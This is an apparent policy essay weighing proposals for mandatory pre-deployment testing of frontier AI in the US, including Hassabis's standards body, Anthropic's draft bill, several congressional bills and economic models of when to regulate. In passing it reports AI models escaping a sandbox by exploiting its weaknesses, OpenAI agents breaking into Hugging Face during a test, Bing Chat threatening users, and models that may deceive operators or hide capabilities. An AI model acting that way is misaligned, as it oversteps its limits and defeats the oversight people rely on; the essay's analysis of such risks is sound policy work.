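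The body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to run those that concern national security. It would test for cyberattack and biological threats, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Any model that scored above the body's benchmark thresholds would count as frontier, wherever it came from and whether or not anyone could download it. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

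Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis adds that the body could become stricter if the danger grew, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised Hassabis's idea for a standards body. Hassabis wanted it to be working by the end of 2026, but Congress has taken other approaches. The American AI Security Act would give the reviews to the NSA, while the FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors.

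A voluntary version could probably start soonest, because companies could fund it without waiting for a law. The mandatory version has no start date because it would begin only after someone decided the tests were good enough, and Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide or by what standard. If AI research is largely automated by late 2027, the body might still be in its trial period.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

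In June, Amodei welcomed the first government measures on frontier AI but worried that they were at least a year behind the technology. He called for mandatory third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that he wanted an agency with power to block releases, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which also called for public disclosure of test results and incidents.

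Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and shared it with members of Congress. The framework covers companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the bill, these companies would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

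Anthropic's bill would give the government much less power to block a model than regulators have over aircraft. An aircraft can't fly until the regulator approves it, but a model could go ahead unless the government stopped it. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The judge would need evidence of a foreseeable danger in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

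The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That list omits automated research, the fourth area in Amodei's June proposal. The government could know that a company was about to hand its research over to AI and have no grounds to intervene until one of the three listed dangers appeared. This is a serious gap if the forecasts of short timelines are right, although regular reviews would give officials a chance to notice the danger early.

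### Two bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to requiring a conventional pre-deployment test. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

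The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a similar feature in OpenAI's proposal for mandatory CAISI tests, pointing out that the requirement would only be as strong as the agency's capacity to finish the work. Without a deadline, though, an understaffed agency could hold up every new model. A government that adopts this rule therefore has to pay for enough examiners from the first day.

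The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has no such review period. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties increase with their size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

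Its strongest provision is an emergency power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". This would be quicker than going to a judge first and would cover models that a company never releases. It would also give one official a lot of power over companies that the administration may be in conflict with, so Londoño's worry applies here too.

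The bills also define frontier models differently. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, even before training ends, but it misses a model that becomes dangerous with little training. Hassabis's benchmarks would identify such a model, but only after someone had tested it, and a developer could avoid the rules by aiming for a score just below the threshold. Revenue thresholds spare small companies but could exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, is meant to cover such laboratories.

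### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The Democrats still can't pass a testing law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, about 30 more votes than they have in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Some Republican votes are conceivable, since Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety.

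Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees in mid-November. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and published a summary of the new version on 19 November, but not the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, so it is the bill that most directly addresses the danger described in forecasts that AGI will arrive soon.

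Her other main change is that the new version would override only weaker state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. An earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

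*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If time horizons double every four months, they double nine times in three years, growing about 500-fold. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. Both concerns can be met if federal rules are already working when state laws are overridden. Overriding the state laws first would leave a gap of months or years, possibly in 2027.

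Members of Congress have made several other proposals. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for continuous testing by the government and third parties but leaves the penalties to be worked out later. Senator Mark Warner proposes a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists.

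If the American AI Security Act passed, the Commerce Department would still have to write detailed regulations. With approval from Congress in March 2027 and six months for the department's work, the first mandatory review could start that September, later than several of the dates the AI Futures Project has projected for a superhuman AI researcher.

### Thirty days and the pace of releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Claude Fable 5.2 by 12 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*). The releases were about 36 days apart on average. If each model had gone through a 30-day review, examiners would have been testing an Anthropic model most of the time.

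They would also have had other companies' models to test. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, covers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Hydrogen and Neon, all from the same month as Fable 5.2. Some, such as the small model Hydrogen, might fall below the federal threshold for review, but outsiders can't check because the threshold is classified.

The average number of reviews under way at once equals the number of models submitted per day times the number of days each review takes. Suppose five companies each submit a model every 36 days. Examiners would be working on about four models at a time if each review took 30 days (5 × 30/36), and about eight if each took 60.

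They would also have to complete about four reviews a month. CAISI completed about 40 assessments between 2023 and May 2026, which is fewer than two a month even if it did none in its first six months. CAISI may be working faster now, and there would be fewer models to review if the five companies didn't all keep up Anthropic's pace. But if the NSA began reviews under the American AI Security Act at CAISI's average rate, it would miss more than half of its deadlines, and developers could release those models without a finished review.

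For a single model, 30 days is fairly long by current standards, ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. Neither 30 nor 90 days is long enough for a trial with human volunteers.

A longer review is more likely to be out of date when it ends. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by 19 per cent in 30 days and by 68 per cent in 90. By the end of a 90-day review, the developer could be using a considerably stronger model internally than the one examiners had just tested. Regulators could avoid this by starting tests during training and using the final month to test changes made since the last round. Examiners would then need continuing access to a company's models, as Cantwell's framework implies, rather than a new appointment for each release.

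### Who controls the tests

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is the most common objection to Hassabis's design. The companies would pay for the body and help write its first tests, and many of its experts would have worked for them. Mowshowitz agrees with the forecaster Peter Wildeford that copying FINRA increases this danger. He thinks the body would be worth having only in addition to a government regulator, as FINRA has the SEC above it. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, rejects any arrangement that gives the industry regulatory power.

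Hassabis's plan has some protection against capture. Federal agencies would oversee the body, outsiders would sit on its board, and it would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass. The delay in writing those tests is the weak point, because the companies would know the tests best during the first year or two, the period that matters under the short forecasts. A compulsory fee set by law would also be safer than voluntary contributions, because a company could not threaten to withdraw its money after a bad result.

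Government testing avoids most of these conflicts of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But a government body is exposed to politics, as shown by the CAISI director who served only four days.

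Dividing the work would reduce both problems. An aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons risks might need testers with national security expertise, while third parties could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. If both groups also ran some of the same tests, neither could easily hide a bad result.

### Models that companies never release

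Eli Tyre asked whether a company that keeps its best model to itself would escape the tests in Hassabis's plan. The same question applies to the June order. Aaron Scher, a researcher who wants to halt the race for superintelligence, thinks much of the risk comes from internal deployment. The evidence from 2026 supports him. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking an internal test, and one of the models behind them was unreleased.

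After the attack on Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to build the technical means to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside such a test.

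Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends. The department would have 90 days to write the rules, so the bill is one of the few proposals that could be in force by spring 2027. The bill would be far more useful without the exception for tests that reach outside systems.

Defenders of release-based rules can reply that a release is a clear event, while a company changes its internal models constantly and could not wait 30 days each time. That is a good argument against repeating the same review for internal use, but there are other ways to oversee it. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and the audits in Trahan's new version would examine how far AI is building its successors. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also agreed to let outside evaluators work within the company in some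 form. Evaluators inside the company could notice a dangerous internal model in days, but the company can end their access unless a law protects it.

### What happens to a model that fails

Hassabis offers part of a plan for a model that turns out to be dangerous, though Nate Soares complained that he had none. Once passing the tests became mandatory, a model that failed could not enter the US market, and the testing body could coordinate a slowdown. Scher doubts that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown. His doubt is reasonable, because keeping a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from using it for research or to train a successor.

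Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could recommend specific fixes. This would work better for a model with weak safeguards than for one that is dangerous in itself, where the only thing to recommend may be not deploying it. Under Anthropic's bill or the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop such a model, but only after showing that a disaster was near. A simulated attack in a test, like those AISI saw from Astra, might not persuade a judge of that.

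Legislators could decide in advance what each kind of test result leads to. For example, a model that helps novices with biological weapons might require stronger filters and a second test, while one that escapes its test environment might have to stay offline until its developer can explain why it escaped. Companies would then know what to prepare for, and officials would have less room to punish a company they disliked. The rules would be harder to write for automated research, because nobody has agreed on how to measure it or what limit to set.

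### Foreign developers and open models

US rules have the least power over foreign developers, particularly Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a model. Hassabis would apply his tests to any frontier model, wherever it was made. A foreign company that wants to sell in the US would have a reason to cooperate, but one that only posts its model online would not, and nobody can withdraw the weights once people have copied them.

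Gottheimer's separate bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This might protect government systems from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same models to attack a hospital.

Testing still has some value in these cases. Examiners can download an open model without anyone's permission, as METR has done with three Chinese ones, and warn hospitals and software companies about what it can do. But the warning comes after the release, so defenders get no head start.

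The short forecasts make this objection somewhat less pressing, because the leading US companies would probably be first to automate AI research. Rules that bind five American developers could then cover the most dangerous models for a while. How long they would do so depends on how far behind foreign developers are, which US testing rules can't control. Hassabis hopes an American body would lead to shared international standards, while Scher thinks only a long-term treaty would be enough.

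## Weighing early against late action

A government that wants a testing regime has to decide when to start building it, without knowing when the danger will arrive or how well the tests will work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence may lead to rules that do nothing or cause harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which is part of a series that world leaders requested at a summit in 2023.

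The dilemma is severe for AI because the best models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Thresholds based on training computation, for example, don't count the gains developers now get by letting a model compute for longer on each answer. AI companies also own much of the evidence governments need, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

The report's estimate of what AI agents can do was soon out of date. In February 2026, it was that they could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's 80 per cent time horizon for the best model was about three hours.

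David Collingridge of the University of Aston described an older version of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. Once they know the effects, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case, because the developer can't undo it.

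The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentioned two approaches that might ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on measures to take if new evidence of risk appears. They can also require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model, so that uncertainty about its safety delays the release rather than regulation.

### When waiting pays

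*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of when it makes sense to hold back a promising technology. In the model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If a disaster does happen, some of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.

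A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds μ × λ × η × *loss*. Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck with the technology, and *loss* is the present value of what being stuck would cost. With the paper's example values of 20 per cent for μ, 5 per cent for λ and 50 per cent for η, the expected cost in the first year is 0.5 per cent of *loss*. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, so switching is justified in more sectors.

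With those values, it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt a technology that grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth slows adoption because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, and because a few years' delay matters less compared with the long-run benefits. If the damage would be small relative to the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

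The 40- and 60-year figures depend on assumed values, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their results. Their argument also supports delaying the technology rather than the rules, because companies bear only part of the damage and so adopt too early without regulation. One remedy in the paper is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of high-risk ones until a disaster seems unlikely enough.

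The model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, showed that the conclusion can change if people learn only by using the technology. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

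Gans's argument is persuasive for harms of that kind, but weaker for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where one bad outcome could be irreversible and testers can learn a lot before release. He doesn't recommend unlimited release. His earlier article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), favors small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

Two newer papers consider how to limit a technology while still learning about it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers a regulator who doesn't know whether a company learns more from expanding a technology or from waiting. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how fast the company can expand, which the regulator adjusts over time. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes a policy closer to pre-deployment testing. The regulator first decides whether a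 system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, and after a trial uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. A tax on expected harm would work less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what developers expect.

How long to wait also depends on whether knowledge or danger grows faster. In a climate example, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, since capabilities change within months and evidence of harm takes longer to collect.

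Governments also can't learn to test well just by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, compares full deployment, waiting and a limited pilot. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot is worth its cost only if it improves the later decision. By analogy, the voluntary first phase in Hassabis's plan would give examiners experience before anyone had the power to block a release.

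The case for starting early is weaker for a pause in AI development than for testing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives conditions under which a short pause is worth more if it begins later. A short pause that starts early may end before the danger comes, whereas a testing body that starts early can still be working then.

### A worked example

Whether starting early helps depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a testing regime takes two years to build and a government can start now or in two years. The regime would be ready in year 2 if the government starts now and in year 4 if it waits, so starting now makes a difference only if the danger arrives between those dates.

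Suppose also that the danger has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If *m* is the median number of years until it arrives, the chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is 2^(−t/m). The chance that it arrives between years 2 and 4 is therefore 2^(−2/m) − 2^(−4/m).

| Median arrival (*m*) | Before year 2 | Years 2 to 4 | After year 4 | Extra years of protection from a continuing danger |
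|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 94% | 6% | under 1% | 1.96 |
| 2 years | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.28 |
| 5 years | 24% | 18% | 57% | 0.68 |
| 24 years | 6% | 5% | 89% | 0.17 |

Starting now is worthwhile if the chance in the third column, multiplied by the loss the regime would avert, exceeds the extra cost of acting early. If the regime would avert a loss of $100 billion, starting now is worth up to about $25 billion when the median is two years and up to about $5 billion when it is 24 years, which is roughly how far away the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 could therefore support starting now if the extra cost is low.

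With a median of six months, close to the shortest forecasts, an early start is worth only about $6 billion. The danger would be far more urgent, but a testing regime that takes two years to build would almost certainly come too late. A government that believed this forecast should first take measures that work within weeks or months, such as giving an existing institute legal access to the companies' internal models.

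These calculations treat the danger as a single event, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but cyberattacks are a continuing danger. If they become much worse next year, people will still need protection in years 2 to 4, and a regime started now would provide it two years sooner. The last column of the table shows the average extra protection from starting early. For a continuing danger, a shorter forecast always strengthens the case for starting now, although people would still need quicker measures for the first two years.

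The calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of *m*, but planners don't have to choose a single value. If they consider all four medians equally likely, they can average the chances in the third column, which gives about 14 per cent. The assumption of a constant yearly risk is also crude. If capabilities have to build up before the danger is possible, less of the risk falls in the first few months.

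### Faster regimes and better tests

The lead time matters most when the danger is close. The next table shows the chance that the regime is ready in time for a single event if work starts now, but not if it starts two years later.

| Median arrival | Six-month lead time | Two-year lead time | Four-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 years | 42% | 25% | 13% |
| 5 years | 23% | 18% | 14% |
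| 24 years | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Cutting the lead time from two years to six months makes an early start eight times as valuable if the median is six months, but barely changes its value if the median is 24 years. The White House finalised its voluntary procedure in about two months, so a short lead time is possible for a modest regime.

But a quick regime will probably test less well. Suppose a quick regime takes six months to set up and averts 20 per cent of the harm from any danger that arrives after that, while a thorough one takes two years and averts 60 per cent. If the median time until the danger arrives is six months, the quick regime averts 10 per cent of the expected harm and the thorough one about 4 per cent. If the median is two years, the quick regime averts 17 per cent and the thorough one 30 per cent. The quick regime does better only if the median is less than about 11 months.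 A government that could afford both could use the quick one until the thorough one was ready.

The evidence on how well tests work is too mixed to say whether 20 or 60 per cent is realistic. If a regime averted nothing, because examiners missed the danger or nobody acted on their findings, starting it early would waste money at any value of *m*.

### The costs of haste

An early law could lock in bad tests. *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, a newsletter article, warns that laws can stay in force for decades after their faults become obvious. As an example, it blames the National Environmental Policy Act, a US review law that took effect in 1970, for slowing construction.

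Suppose a government would write better tests if it waited two years, but could never change the tests it adopts. Leaving other costs aside, it should start now only if today's tests would avert more than a share 2^(−2/m) of the harm that the later tests would avert, where m is the median forecast of years until AGI. That share is 94 per cent if the median is 24 years, 76 per cent if it is five years, 50 per cent if it is two years and 6 per cent if it is six months. People who expect AGI late are therefore right to worry about locking in poor tests, while those who expect it soon should accept much cruder ones.

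The worry largely disappears if the government can replace the tests later. An early regime could adopt the better tests in year 4, after giving some protection for the previous two years. A law can make such changes easier by specifying who must submit models and what access examiners get, while letting the testing body choose the tests.

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommended treating risk management like an AI product, releasing it early and improving it with use. But a bad law is harder to withdraw than a bad product, because a legislature may take years to repeal it. A sunset clause would help by ending the law on a set date unless legislators renew it, though a useful regime could then lapse during a political dispute. The testing body should also be able to change its tests without waiting for the renewal.

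Haste can also burden new companies. A review that costs $5 million would take half the revenue of a company earning $10 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the position of libertarians such as Adam Thierer, who favours "permissionless innovation" and would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Exempting companies with weaker models removes most of the burden on start-ups. But it doesn't help a new company that reaches the frontier, the kind of competitor established companies have most reason to fear, so public funding for reviews would be fairer than a flat fee.

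The most serious drawback of testing may be false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid particular kinds of harmful behaviour. If tests averted 20 per cent of the harm but led companies that passed them to drop other precautions that would have averted 30 per cent, the public would be safer without the tests. To reduce this risk, examiners can publish what they didn't test, and regulators can require companies to keep monitoring a model after it passes.

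### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to put certain protections in place if an AI model gains a certain capability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky says these commitments are meant to prepare for fast and unpredictable changes in AI without slowing the technology unnecessarily. He adds that a company making one should be ready to delay deployment if the protections aren't in place.

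For example, a developer might promise that if a model could help novices make biological weapons, it would tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. Several companies strengthened their safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that their report covers, the company must halt further development of a model rated Critical until its safeguards meet the required standard.

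These commitments make early action cheaper. In the worked example with a median of 24 years, the capability has about an 11 per cent chance of appearing within four years. If a rule would cost companies $1 billion over those four years, making it conditional on the capability cuts the expected cost to at most $110 million, plus the cost of checking for the capability. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can also support the same rule, because those who expect AGI later expect the rule's costs to come later.

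Such a rule still needs good tests from the start, because someone has to notice when the capability appears. If a model can hide what it can do, the protections may never take effect. The capability could also appear suddenly. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that after another breakthrough like the transformer, companies might reach AGI within a few months of training. That estimate is speculative, but it explains why the post calls for having the framework in place before anyone needs it.

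Companies may also fail to keep their promises. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and cite a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary commitments. The frameworks usually don't set explicit numerical limits on risk, as the rules for aviation and nuclear power do.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that the conditions people would have set in 2020 for pausing AI have been met or nearly met, including signs of deception. Its author wants companies to pause now, as they would have promised to do then. This is a fair warning that people get used to each new capability and move the threshold. But some of those thresholds may have been badly chosen, and developers now know more about which behaviours are dangerous. A legislature could allow for both possibilities by letting regulators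 change a threshold only if they publish their reasons before a model reaches it.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

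In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies decide what to disclose. Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

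Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' tactics for delaying regulation. They point out that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the article didn't disclose these ties. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument more carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Some risks are uncertain, and some researchers with no stake in an AI company say so too.

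The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to keep records or assess risks. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to hurry with process rules, because those produce the missing evidence.

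They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. None requires a government to decide in advance which AI risk is most serious. Records that courts and the public can examine also affect a company's behaviour, since no company wants to be caught ignoring a danger it wrote down. But without a legal duty to keep records, companies have a reason to write down as little as possible.

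By July 2025, Bommasani and his co-authors had moved much closer to this position. With three new colleagues, they urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor AI after deployment and protect independent researchers from legal action. They also acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. This time they disclosed their own company ties. In 2024 they had already proposed a blueprint matching policies to conditions that might arise, which Transformer described as strikingly similar to if-then commitments.

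The two groups still differ on what governments should measure. Bommasani's group emphasises marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory did measure marginal risk, but the models it tested were outdated by the time the results appeared. If governments required such a measurement before every rule, they would be regulating old models.

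California eventually took a middle course. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested, discussed the evidence dilemma at length. The law the state then passed requires developers to make disclosures, but not to get permission before a release.

Pre-deployment testing includes both process regulation (a duty to give examiners access and publish the results) and substantive regulation (a power to block a model). By either group's reasoning, governments can justify the duty now and make the blocking power depend on what the tests find.

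Casper and colleagues probably underestimate how burdensome process rules can be, though. They describe the main downside of registering models as some unnecessary paperwork, which is reasonable for a registration form. But the National Environmental Policy Act is also a process law. It requires agencies to study a project's effects but not to choose the least harmful option, and critics still blame it for long delays. A duty to test would be less likely to cause similar delays if examiners had a deadline and a limit on what they could demand.

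## Whether the case for testing depends on AGI being near

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is close, asked for pre-release tests three years before Hassabis did. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus recalls proposing "preflight testing" to the US Senate in 2023. He wanted the tests to be independent, transparent and preferably mandatory, and suggested that examiners weigh risks against benefits, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, probably expects AGI sooner than Marcus does, but Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that the two seemed to be converging on what to do about AI's risks.

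### Testing for dangers that already exist

Whether a model that is ready for release is worth testing doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Testing is worthwhile if *p* × *a* × *L* is greater than the combined cost of the test and any delay, where *p* is the chance that the untested model would enable a disaster, *L* is the damage from that disaster, and *a* is the share of the damage that testing would avert.

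As an invented example, suppose *p* is 2 per cent, *L* is $10 billion and *a* is 30 per cent. The expected benefit is then $60 million per model. A $5 million test that runs while the developer is finishing the model is clearly worth it, but a test that also delays the product by a month, at a cost of $100 million, would cost more than the expected benefit. Present dangers therefore support early access for examiners more strongly than they support a waiting period for every model.

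Hassabis says that frontier models already cause problems for cybersecurity, that biological and nuclear threats "may soon emerge", and that the problem of controlling self-improving systems is "on the horizon". Only the last depends much on AGI being near. Axios found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all cite cyber and biological dangers as grounds for rules, and would limit those rules to a small class of frontier models.

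The evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks, where AISI's results support the companies' warnings, than for biology, where the only randomised trial found no significant benefit to novices. But a biological attack could cause far more than $10 billion in damage, so even a small chance of one can justify a test.

Someone who cares only about present dangers could accept a fairly modest regime, with cyber tests, precautionary biology tests and a way to warn defenders. The June executive order already provides much of the cyber part.

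### What a nearby AGI would add

If AGI may be only a year or two away, examiners also need to test whether a model deceives its operators, sabotages safety work or can do AI research without human help. A model that does any of these things could be dangerous even if no criminal gets access to it.

They would also need to look inside the companies. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, stresses that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it. If research runs at twice its old speed, the company makes six months' worth of progress in that time. At ten times the old speed, it makes two and a half years' worth, and a model tested just before release would be long out of date.

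Developers' internal use of their models needs some oversight even if AGI is far off. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that OpenAI paused the internal deployment of an unreleased model because of its behaviour. The model had instructions to post a result on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but OpenAI was running it in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor whole tasks, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm. This monitoring doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI, but the same escape would matter far more if the model could also improve itself.

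A short timeline also leaves less time to correct mistakes. If Hassabis's standards body started work in January 2027 and revised its tests every quarter, it would complete 12 revisions by January 2030 but only three by October 2027.

These additions can be worth making even if AGI probably isn't near. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a podcast discussion between the AI researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he sees about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, AI will improve so rapidly that it becomes more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case.

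### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an influential sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that a new AI capability takes a long time to affect the economy, because companies have to build products around it, change how their staff work and comply with regulations. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor also argued in a May 2025 essay that AGI is not a milestone, because no capability threshold will have sudden effects. If they are right, the date of AGI matters little, even if it is 2027.

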